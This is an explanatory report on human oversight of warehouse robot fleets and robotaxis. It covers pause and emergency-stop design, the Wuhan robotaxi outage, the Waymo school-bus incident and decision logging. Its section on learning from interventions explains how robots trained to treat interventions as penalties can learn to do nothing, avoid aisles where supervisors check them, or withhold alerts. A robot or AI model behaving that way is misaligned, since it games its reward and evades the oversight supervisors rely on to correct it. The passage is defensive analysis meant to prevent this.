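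Cancelling deletes the order. A robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next point where it can stop. With points 2 metres apart and a braking distance of 2 metres, that can be almost 4 metres away. The robot also finishes any action that it can't interrupt. It is then idle, and the coordinator has to send a new order that starts from where it stands. A pause suits a short interruption after which the old plan still works. If someone has closed the aisle, cancelling is safer because it leaves the robot no old plan to resume.

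The messaging software sends both commands as "best effort" messages, once each and without checking that they arrive. If each of 200 robots has a 1 percent chance of missing a pause command, an average of two will keep driving, and the chance that all 200 stop is only about 13 percent. Sending the command a second time raises that chance to 98 percent if the losses are independent, but a robot in a spot without reception will miss both. The coordinator therefore has to wait for each robot to report that it has paused, and alert a supervisor to those that haven't.

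Ending a pause can be more dangerous than starting one. Some robots have a pause button, but depending on the configuration, a resume command sent over the network can also restart a robot that somebody paused by hand. A worker might pause a robot to pull a strip of plastic from under a wheel, and a supervisor 50 metres away might select "resume all" while the worker is still reaching under it. Anyone who needs to reach under a robot should use its emergency stop rather than the pause button.

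The current version, 3.0.0, whose release VDA (2026) announced in April, also lets the coordinator give robots rules for areas of the floor. Robots may not enter a blocked zone, and any robot already inside must stop. A supervisor who draws a blocked zone around a fire exit to clear it would therefore stop any robot already in front of the door. Robots need permission to enter a release zone, and the designer chooses whether a robot that loses permission inside should stop, continue or leave. "Leave" is usually the right setting for the area around an exit, but the default is to stop.

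Permission for a release zone can have an expiry time, so a robot that has lost its connection can still leave when the permission expires. But not every robot supports zones, and a robot under an emergency stop can't drive out of one.

### Which robots a red button stops

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. Its current edition (ISO, 2015) devotes a clause to the "span of control", the part of the machinery that one emergency stop device acts on. The span of a conveyor belt's stop button can stay the same for years, but a robot in a fleet may be covered by the button in aisle 9 now and by the one in aisle 11 a minute later.

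Something other than the coordinator should keep track of which robots are in a stop button's zone, as with zone speed limits. The button can send its signal to every robot, and each robot's safety controller can use floor markers to work out whether the robot is inside the zone. If the controller can't determine this, it should stop the robot.

Having the button stop all 200 robots would avoid the need to define zones, but each robot that stops somewhere awkward creates another problem, and staff may hesitate to press a button that halts the whole building. According to the sensor maker Leuze, a button's zone should, where appropriate, cover more than one machine and can include everything visible from the button. Zones may also overlap. In a warehouse, the zone should at least cover any robot that could reach the person within the next few seconds, including those about to turn in from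 a neighbouring aisle.

Anyone who presses a stop button needs to know which robots it stops, because they may act on that belief immediately. For example, a picker might press the red button on a robot and kneel to help an injured colleague. That button stops only that robot, and another may come around the corner at full speed. Its scanner should detect the two people, but the picker could have stopped it too by pressing the button on the wall instead.

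A stop button that acts on a limited area must have a sign saying so, but Leuze points out that the standard doesn't clearly define what the sign should look like. The warehouse could mark the zone's edge with a blue line on the floor and put a blue plate behind the button with the words "Stops all robots inside the blue line". Each robot could also switch on a blue light when it receives the stop signal, so that people can see whether the signal has reached it.

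According to IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, the standard lists entrances and exits among suitable places for them and recommends a height of 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. The trade publication Control Design suggests that maintenance staff who work on live equipment carry wireless emergency stops. Portable stops add the risk that someone will grab one when it isn't connected. *IFA position on active and inactive emergency stop devices*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), cites a rule that an active device must have a red actuator whether or not its light is on. A supervisor's screen shouldn't use a similar red button for an ordinary pause command.

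### When standing still is dangerous

The safest state for a machine depends on where it is and what it is doing. A stopped robot can trap people by blocking a fire exit, or keep a fire door from closing. A robot holding a heavy load may drop it if the power goes off, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind.

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the state that a machine should reach when it can't continue. It should keep the remaining risk acceptable until help arrives. A fleet needs a stricter version, since a hundred machines may need to stop at once and can't all use the same parking place. Each machine should also be able to reach this state without the coordinator or the network, because losing one of these may be the reason for stopping.

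A good stopped state for a warehouse robot is standing still with the brakes on and the load lowered, clear of exits, fire doors and walkways. VDA's rule that a disconnected robot drives to its last released point can help keep these areas clear. If the coordinator never ends a released stretch on a walkway, a robot that loses its connection halfway across will finish crossing before it stops.

A humanoid should put down what it is holding, move away from stairs and people, and sit or kneel so that it can't fall if its motors lose power. Two robots carrying one object have to lower it together, because if one freezes as soon as it detects a fault, the other may be left with the whole weight.

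Drones can hover only as long as their batteries last. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drones fly back to one landing pad with five minutes of battery left. If each landing takes ten seconds, only 30 will land in time. Each drone in a swarm therefore needs its own landing place, away from people, and its own height for the flight there, both stored on the drone before take-off.

A robotaxi should park outside the traffic lanes, clear of junctions and emergency entrances, where passengers can get out safely and reach a person by phone. It should stop in a lane with flashing lights only when it can no longer drive safely, and losing the connection to a control centre doesn't by itself make it unsafe to drive. Stopped cars can create work for other people even when nobody is hurt. After San Francisco's power cut, the city's head of emergency management complained that officers and responders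 had to move robotaxis themselves (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. The traffic police's emergency line began receiving reports at around 8:57 pm, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Videos showed cars with their hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated highways, and other drivers steering around them. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic police officer who put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

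Early the next morning, the police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure". They said all passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. Accounts of collisions differ. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars, while EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) reports that there were no accidents.

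Wang interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The app showed his trip as still in progress, and customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car pulled off the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took almost two hours. Baidu offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

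One passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person who told him he could get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) quotes another who said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls, and that he rang the ordinary customer line more than 20 times before anyone answered. The help service therefore worked for some people and failed others, which could happen if too many called at once.

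#### What caused it

The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped together. A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but it cites no investigation.

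Lu's account fits this explanation, since his car could still drive once the emergency system responded. But faulty instructions from the central computers or a bad software update could also have stopped many cars at once. The "network issue" message isn't independent evidence, because it came from the company's own system.

On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it would publish the results of its investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't explained the cause or what it had changed.

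The cause of the outage hasn't been confirmed, but stopping was a bad outcome for many of these cars. They stood in traffic lanes, and some passengers judged it too dangerous to get out. If the cars stopped there because they were following their minimal risk strategy, that strategy was wrong for those roads, but better parking instructions wouldn't have helped if a fault prevented the cars from driving any further.

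#### How regulators responded

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting trials or expanding to other cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, told officials from cities with robotaxis to carry out a full safety review and strengthen their supervision, EFE reports. The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities were issuing permits again.

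Residents had seen Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's streets since early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could reportedly book rides in three districts, though in one of them customers waited a long time for a car. FintecDaily described this as a cautious, partial restart on quieter suburban roads.

China has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. According to the 数智研究社 commentary, the version completed in June requires a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own systems, rather than relying on a remote assistant, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement's effect will depend largely on whether regulators accept a stop in a traffic lane as "reasonable".

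### Twelve robots and a blocked exit

In the example warehouse, aisle 20 runs along the outer wall and is one robot wide. A walkway crosses it halfway along and leads to a fire exit. Twelve robots are driving through the aisle in a line when two boxes fall from the shelf that robot 3 is carrying. A picker at the crossing presses the emergency stop.

At 2 metres per second, the robots travel another 2.4 metres and stop after 2.2 seconds. Robot 5 stops on the walkway and blocks the exit. The other 188 robots keep working, but three of them are already cleared to drive stretches that lead into aisle 20. They would stop at its entrance and block the cross-aisle, so the coordinator pauses them earlier and sends the rest another way.

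The staff then work in this order:

1. A supervisor checks the cameras for people in the aisle, and a worker goes there to look between the robots.
2. The worker switches robot 5 to manual mode, releases its brakes and pushes it 1.5 metres forward into the gap behind robot 4. The exit is now clear.
3. The worker picks up the boxes and checks that the shelf on robot 3 is stable.
4. The coordinator cancels the other 11 robots' orders and waits until each reports that it is idle.
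5. The worker and the supervisor compare the robots' reported positions with where they actually are, and check their loads and scanners.
6. The worker resets the button, and the supervisor acknowledges the stop for the robots. Nothing moves yet.
7. The coordinator sends robot 1 away alone at low speed. After 30 seconds without trouble, it releases robot 2, then the rest one by one from front to back, ten seconds apart.

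The last robot leaves a little over two minutes after the first. Only then may the three robots outside enter the aisle.

The exit comes before the boxes because people may need it at any moment. Robot 5 goes into manual mode because this deletes its order, so it has nothing to resume. In VDA's other mode for human intervention, called "intervened", the robot keeps its order and continues when someone switches it back to automatic. The emergency stop doesn't delete the other robots' orders, so the coordinator cancels them before anyone resets the button.

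The worker has to reset the emergency stop in person. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that ISO 13850 allows a reset only through a deliberate human action at the device that someone pressed, so a control centre can't do it. However, VDA's status messages include a site-wide emergency stop that staff acknowledge remotely. This is compatible with the standard if the worker first resets the button on the wall and the remote acknowledgement only saves staff from walking to each robot.

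Better traffic rules could have made the blocked exit less likely. A robot 1 metre long is at least partly on the 1.2-metre walkway for 2.2 metres of travel. In this line, a new robot arrives every 3.1 metres, so a stop at a random moment leaves one on the walkway 71 percent of the time. If the coordinator spaced the robots so that one arrived every 20 metres, the figure would be 11 percent. Routing robots away from the exit would reduce it to zero, but they would have to drive farther.

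### Restarting from an old picture

The restart gets more dangerous if the coordinator crashes during the stop and loads a shared picture it saved four minutes earlier. In that picture, the aisle is open, no boxes are on the floor and robot 5 hasn't reached the walkway.

VDA's rules catch some of the resulting mistakes. A robot must reject an order that starts too far from its position, an update older than the one it already has, and a new order while another is still active. These checks catch the coordinator's errors about the robot itself, but not its errors about anything else on the floor. If robot 70 is where the old picture shows it, it will accept a route through aisle 20 even though a worker is still picking up boxes there. Only robot 70's own safety layer then protects the worker. The coordinator may also send 30 more robots the same way and fill the aisle again.

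The position check can fail if the coordinator sends a robot the wrong position. The coordinator has a command to set a robot's position, which is useful when the robot has lost it. If the command gives robot 5 its old position, the robot may record itself as still west of the walkway and accept an order that starts there. During a restart, the coordinator shouldn't send this command until a person has confirmed the robot's location.

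The coordinator should keep every robot stopped while it rebuilds its record of the fleet. It can request a fresh status report from all 200 robots and ignore any report from before the restart. If only 197 answer, the other three could be anywhere along their last released stretches, so the coordinator has to close those stretches until someone finds the robots. This works only if the coordinator records each release before sending it. Otherwise a robot may be driving on a stretch that is missing from the restarted coordinator's records.

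Robots' reports can't restore everything after a crash. For example, they don't show that a supervisor closed aisle 14 because of oil, so the coordinator has to store closures separately and keep them in force when it restarts. People's old positions are no use, because a picker walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 360 metres in four minutes. The coordinator therefore has to restart as if someone could be in any aisle.

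## Letting people correct or overrule a decision

Supervisors often disagree with a coordinator without needing to stop the fleet. A robot may be on the wrong job, or the coordinator may have closed an aisle because of a shadow. An override is any human action that stops, cancels, replaces or corrects a decision of the coordinator or a robot. Short of a stop, supervisors in the example warehouse can intervene in six ways:

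| Intervention | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or veto | Refuse to reopen aisle 14 after a spill | The supervisor approves without looking |
| Reassign | Give robot 62's delivery to robot 70 | Robot 70's own delivery has to wait |
| Correct the shared picture | Mark a dark patch in aisle 9 as a shadow | If the correction is wrong, it misleads every robot |
| Change priorities | Move a hospital's order to the front | Other orders miss their truck |
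| Advise | Tell a robot that the object ahead is an empty bag | The robot rejects good advice or follows bad advice |
| Drive by hand | Steer a robot out of a corner | Another robot's route crosses its path |

Correcting the shared picture has the widest effect because the coordinator uses it for all its plans, but the correction may not last. A minute after the supervisor marks the patch as a shadow, the camera takes another image, the image model labels the patch as liquid again, and the aisle closes. The correction therefore needs an expiry time and a rule for what new evidence can replace it. For example, it could hold for an hour unless the patch grows.

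Driving a robot by hand affects the fewest robots, but the coordinator can't predict where the person will steer, so it has to keep other robots out of the area. The driven robot's own safety layer also has to stay on.

People can also advise robots in ordinary language. Humanoid says that in KinetIQ, the four-layer system for humanoid robots, an operator can send one robot a new instruction, a hint or a correction without steering it, and the robot's planning layer then revises its plan. But ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, "Leave the tote at the station" could mean "put it down there" or "don't pick it up". The robot should display its new plan before acting on such an instruction.

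### An input or a command

A designer has to decide whether an override is one more input for the coordinator to weigh or a command it must obey.

Suppose an electrician is about to work in aisle 9, and a supervisor asks the coordinator to keep robots out. The coordinator chooses the plan with the lowest total travel time. If it treats the request as an input, it might add a penalty of 60 seconds to any plan that uses the aisle. Twenty robots are due to pass through, and a detour would add 4 seconds to each trip, or 80 seconds in total. The penalty is smaller than the delay, so the coordinator still sends the robots past the electrician. If it treats the request as a command, it discards every plan that uses aisle 9 and picks the fastest of the rest.

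A preference, such as using the station nearest the lift when possible, can be given as an input, but a safety restriction has to be a command. Commands can contradict each other. If one supervisor sends robot 62 to station 3 and another closes the only aisle that leads there, no plan satisfies both. The coordinator should report the conflict to both supervisors instead of silently dropping one command.

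Humanoid handles manual overrides, cancellations, reassignments, priority changes and pauses through the same logic as the fleet layer's autonomous decisions. Each one updates the record of the work and causes the software to re-evaluate its assignments. This keeps replanning consistent. When an operator takes a robot off a job, the fleet layer can find another robot and hold back any later step that depends on the job. If the override bypassed the fleet layer, it might keep planning as if the first robot were still assigned.

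The risk is that the override has no independent path to the robot, so an operator's decision may never arrive if the fleet layer crashes or misinterprets it. Humanoid also describes assignments as soft and reversible, and its software continually re-evaluates them. This helps when a robot breaks down, but it could also let the software undo an operator's choice a minute later. The company doesn't say whether an override binds later decisions. Its description covers the AI software, so the robots may have separate stop circuits that it doesn't mention.

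The example warehouse can get both benefits by sending each safety-related override to both the coordinator and the separate software that holds commands for approval. The coordinator replans, and the approval software blocks any new route into aisle 9 until the override expires. This second check has nothing to block unless the coordinator fails to apply the override, in which case the robots wait outside the aisle and the supervisors get an alert.

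### What one correction does to other robots

In the narrow aisle from the first section, robot B waits so that A and C can come through from the other end. A supervisor sees B standing in front of an empty aisle and tells it to go. The correction saves B five steps but delays A and C by four steps each.

The supervisor may still be right. B could be carrying an order for a truck that leaves in two minutes, which the coordinator may not know. But the supervisor can only make that choice well if the screen shows the cost to A and C. Before confirming a correction, the supervisor should see:

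- how the software has interpreted it, for example "B enters before A and C"
- which robots get new routes or jobs, and which orders will be late
- which robots are on released stretches and can't change course yet
- how old the information about the floor is
- when the correction expires, and whether it can still be undone.

This preview can go out of date while the supervisor reads it. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres in ten seconds. The software should therefore recalculate the plan when the supervisor confirms, and prompt for confirmation again only if something important has changed, such as another order becoming late. Reading the preview also makes each request take longer, which affects how many supervisors the fleet needs.

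When a supervisor issues an urgent restriction, such as slowing a robot down or closing an aisle, it should take effect immediately, without a preview. The screen can show the consequences afterwards.

Humanoid says that overrides trigger new assignments across the fleet, but doesn't report how many other jobs a typical override changes. An operator could measure this by replaying recorded overrides in simulation and counting the robots whose plans change.

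### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant answered the vehicle's query incorrectly. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 am, the bus was picking up pupils on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had gone by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it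 followed. There was no crash.

The NTSB hasn't determined the cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain what the assistant saw or why they answered "No". The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The assistant only answered a factual question, but the car resumed driving after the answer. A wrong "Yes" about a bus with its signals off would have made the car wait unnecessarily, whereas the wrong "No" was followed by the car driving past a bus that children were boarding. An answer that allows a car to move should therefore need stronger evidence than one that keeps it still. For example, the software could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", or keep the car stationary while its own cameras still detect a stop arm.

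Removing the remote assistant wouldn't necessarily have made the car safer. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update software that could cause a car to slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. The article doesn't give the number of incidents that involved a remote assistant.

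Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better than human drivers. It also noted that the school district had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers in a year. That total doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

### What seven companies told a senator

Three weeks after the Austin incident, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their self-driving vehicles get remote help from people. His office summarised the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

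Most of the companies emphasised that their staff give advice and don't drive. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the self-driving truck company's assistants to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Tesla was the main exception. According to its letter, its staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph.

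| Company | What a remote person can do | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive directly as a last resort | None given |
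| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

Delay matters most when a remote operator drives a vehicle directly. Suppose an image takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and a braking command takes another 0.3 seconds to return. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a car going 10 mph travels about 2.7 metres before it starts braking, compared with about half a metre at 2 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice.

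When a person advises a robot remotely, the time they take to answer usually matters more than the network delay. According to Waymo's letter, its cars receive an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in three seconds. The extra tenth of a second that a message takes from Waymo's overseas centres makes little difference by comparison. Regulators would learn more from measuring how old the assistant's image is by the time the car acts on the answer.

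#### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim, and the case does expose a gap in it. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional says its cars won't proceed if they detect an object in the way. These checks can catch objects in the car's path or about to enter it, but in Austin the lane beside the bus was apparently clear. The danger was that children might cross, and the car had asked a person to check the signals that warn of this.

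If a car requests help because its software has low confidence in what to do, the software has little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, and in those cases a car could compare the answer with its own assessment. The NTSB doesn't say how confident the software was in the Austin car.

Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image. A missing US licence seems unlikely, since the assistant worked in Michigan and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff abroad. An image outdated by normal network delay probably doesn't explain the error either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove on.

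#### The missing intervention rates

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people help their vehicles. May Mobility argued that the rates change constantly and that companies measure them differently, so publishing them could mislead people. Waymo called its rates a trade secret. It also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen.

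Waymo is right that a raw count of requests for help is a poor measure of how well a car drives, since a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one. But that is a reason to publish more detail, because regulators need to know how often a person's answer changed what the vehicle did and how often that change was right.

Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. The company presents this as evidence of better driving, but the percentages don't show whether the number of obstacle cases fell. For example, it could have dropped from 900 out of 1,000 interactions to 60 out of 1,000, or stayed at 900 while total interactions grew to 15,000.

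Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. He has also promised a bill that would set standards for delay, staff qualifications, reporting and where remote assistants work. NHTSA began consulting in July on updating its guidance, including on remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

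From July 2028, California will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Its effect on Waymo's assistants in the Philippines may depend on whether the state considers people who only give advice to be remote drivers.

### Who should win a disagreement

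Letting a person decide may not be the safest option, because people often trust machines too much, a tendency called automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road, and another in which students in a simulated emergency followed robots away from fire exits. These results suggest that having a person in a position to intervene isn't enough. However, the column doesn't give the number of participants in either experiment, and a control room is a very different setting, so the 30 percent figure can't be used to predict how often supervisors will miss errors.

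Suppose the example warehouse's coordinator sends 100 requests to reopen aisles in a month, and two of those aisles are still oily. A supervisor who approves every request without looking is right 98 percent of the time but prevents neither mistake. The operator should measure how many bad requests supervisors refuse. Because bad requests are rare, the operator may have to add fake ones that can't move a robot. It can also have supervisors judge the camera image before they see the coordinator's conclusion.

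The Austin case isn't a clear example of automation bias, because the assistant's answer went against the car's cautious decision to stop for the bus.

People also make mistakes when they intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they tended to step in when it stopped making progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, judged by how well the task could go from that point. The corrections helped overall, but roughly a third to a half were no better than the robot's own action. This was a small study of people guiding a robot's movements, and supervisors who choose between aisles may do better or worse.

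Neither side should win every disagreement. In the example warehouse, the outcome could depend on the subject:

- **Goals and priorities.** The supervisor wins, because the coordinator has no independent way of knowing which customer matters most.
- **Physical limits, such as the speed cap.** The robot's safety layer wins over both.
- **Facts about the site.** The more cautious side wins until someone checks. If a supervisor thinks the floor in aisle 14 is dry but the camera software labels it as wet, the aisle stays closed until a worker looks at it.

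The exception is a robot that blocks a fire exit, which a worker beside it should be able to move by hand immediately.

### Learning from interventions

Developers can use people's corrections to train robots. One method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. Humanoid suggests improving its robots' skills during deployment by "treating fleet operator interventions as negative rewards". If an operator keeps stepping in because a robot drops bottles, the penalties should make the robot less likely to repeat the movements that led to the drops.

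A robot that is penalised in training when people intervene can reduce its penalties by doing the work better or by avoiding situations in which people intervene. What it learns depends on what else the training rewards, why people intervene and whether the robot's behaviour affects their chance of noticing a problem.

#### When the penalty outweighs the task

*MILE* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives a negative reward when a person intervenes and zero at all other times. A robot can therefore get the best possible score, zero, without finishing any work, as long as nobody intervenes.

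*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) tested a method called RLIF, which learned only to avoid interventions, on a landing task. The lander ended up avoiding the ground altogether. The paper's own method, RIFT, also used the lander's behaviour before this training as a guide, and it landed successfully. RLIF performed well when interventions were highly informative, but its results got worse as the interventions became less informative.

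Another way to prevent avoidance is to reward the task as well and keep the penalties small. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last few steps before an intervention, with the largest penalty on the final step:

adjusted reward = task reward − penalty × decay^i

Here, i is 0 for the last step before the person intervened, 1 for the step before that, and so on. If the penalty is 0.1, the decay is 0.5 and the method covers three steps, the penalties for each intervention are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, or 0.175 in total. If completing the task earns 1 point, a robot that finishes after one intervention still earns 0.825. After six interventions, the penalties add up to 1.05, so the robot would score higher by doing nothing. *Res-HIL* therefore limits the total penalty in attempts with many interventions.

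#### When interventions are a poor guide

The method also relies on people stepping in only when the software behaves badly, which *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explicitly assumes. In a fleet, people often step in for other reasons. When the supervisor sent robot B into the narrow aisle early, B had been waiting correctly. Penalising B for that intervention would teach robots not to give way, which would slow the whole fleet.

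Staffing also affects what the robots learn. The participants in the *Q-OIL* study noticed when a robot stalled, so doing nothing would have been a poor way to avoid penalties. A warehouse supervisor with 50 robots may not notice one that works slowly or always leaves the difficult shelves to others, so that robot would receive few penalties.

The problem could be worse if a coordinator learned this way, because it may also control which events produce an alert. Fewer alerts would probably mean fewer interventions, so the training could reward the coordinator for withholding alerts. None of these studies reports this, but an operator can prevent it by keeping the alert rules outside the software that learns.

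#### Safe interruptibility

Research on safe interruptibility, a term Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2016, is about how to stop a learning system without teaching it to prevent or seek interruptions. A system can learn to do this even if the developer adds no penalty for being interrupted.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery through aisle 9 and 8 points for a longer trip through aisle 11. If a supervisor pauses half of the robots in aisle 9 for spot checks, and each paused robot misses its delivery time and earns nothing, the average for aisle 9 falls to 5 points. A robot that learns from these averages will switch to aisle 11, where nobody checks it.

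A safely interruptible robot would still value aisle 9 at 10 points. Some learning methods achieve this by scoring an action by the best the robot could have done next, rather than by what happened after a person took over. The robot needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn what it could have earned.

A developer who counts interventions as negative rewards gives up this property because they want interventions to change the robot's behaviour. That can be reasonable when a person corrects a mistake, but not when they carry out a spot check, press an emergency stop because of another robot or change an order's priority. Supervisors could select a reason for each intervention, and the training software could penalise only interventions marked as corrections.

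#### Learning from what the person did

A developer can also train a robot on the correction itself. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), a person accompanies a robot and can take control at any time. The software chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. When the person takes over, the software records both its own choice and the person's action. It learns from these records without any reward, so there is no penalty for the robot to avoid. But it may copy the person's mistakes, so *Q-OIL* treats human corrections as guidance that the robot doesn't have to follow exactly.

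*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second piece of software to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control to the robot. A human can still take over as a last resort for safety, through a mechanism kept outside the learning system. A fleet's human override should also be kept outside the learning system, so that nothing the robots learn can weaken a supervisor's ability to overrule them.

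Humanoid doesn't say which other rewards it would combine with the penalties or which interventions would count, so we can't predict what its robots would learn. An operator would have to compare the number of interventions with measures that the robots can't influence. Suppose interventions fall from 100 to 40 a day. If deliveries hold steady and random checks find no increase in errors, the robots have probably improved. If deliveries also fall, or the robots start avoiding the aisles where supervisors check them, the training has probably taught them to avoid intervention.

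## Recording decisions and reconstructing an incident

To find out why supervisors stepped in less often this month, or why a robot hit a worker, an investigator has to know what information the coordinator had when it acted. For a passive scheduler, a task log usually provides this, with entries such as "09:14:07, task 5521, robot 62, shelf 308 to station 4". If the investigator also has the scheduler's rules and the data it received, they can work out why it assigned robot 62.

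Investigators can learn very little from the same line in an active coordinator's log. The coordinator may have chosen robot 62 because an image model labelled a nearer robot's aisle as blocked, and the image may no longer exist. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that stops unexpectedly, causing a worker to collide with it. Investigators in the example can't determine why the robot stopped.

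### What a decision record contains

A decision record holds the inputs, software versions, chosen action and human interventions behind one decision. When the coordinator in the example warehouse closes aisle 14 because of spilled oil, its record could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time and record number | 10:02:11.4, record 48,201 | The order of events, and whether a record is missing |
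| Sensor inputs | Fingerprint of camera 31's image, taken at 10:02:10.9 | Exactly what the software received |
| Shared picture | Liquid in aisle 14 (confidence 0.91), three robots inside, age of each robot's last report | Whether the picture was wrong or the choice was |
| Versions and settings | Coordinator 5.2, image model 17, map 88, alarm threshold 0.8 | Which software to use in a replay |
| Options considered | Close the aisle, slow the robots, or send a robot to look, each with its score | How close the decision was |
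| Command sent | Close aisle 14, reroute 17 robots | What the coordinator ordered |
| Acknowledgements | 17 of 17 robots, the last at 10:02:12.6 | Whether the order arrived |
| Human action | None | Who approved or overrode the decision, and what their screen showed |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image changes its fingerprint, so the fingerprint can confirm which image the software used. But nobody can recover the image from its fingerprint, so the operator must also keep the image if investigators may need to see it.

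The record needs to include the coordinator's uncertainty because a single label doesn't show when the evidence was almost evenly split. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) describes a small test in which a robot first reports a gauge as normal, with confidence 0.82, and then as abnormal, with confidence 0.77. The software combines the two reports into a 51.6 percent belief that the gauge is normal, and switches from monitoring the gauge to verifying it. If the log stored only "normal", that switch would look like a fault.

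*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a system that automatically logs each software component's inputs and outputs. The log shows what happens inside a component only if the component's programmer chose to record it. If one component in a coordinator queries a language model three times before returning an answer, the automatic log may contain only the final answer. An auditor should therefore pick a few decisions and check that the log includes their internal steps.

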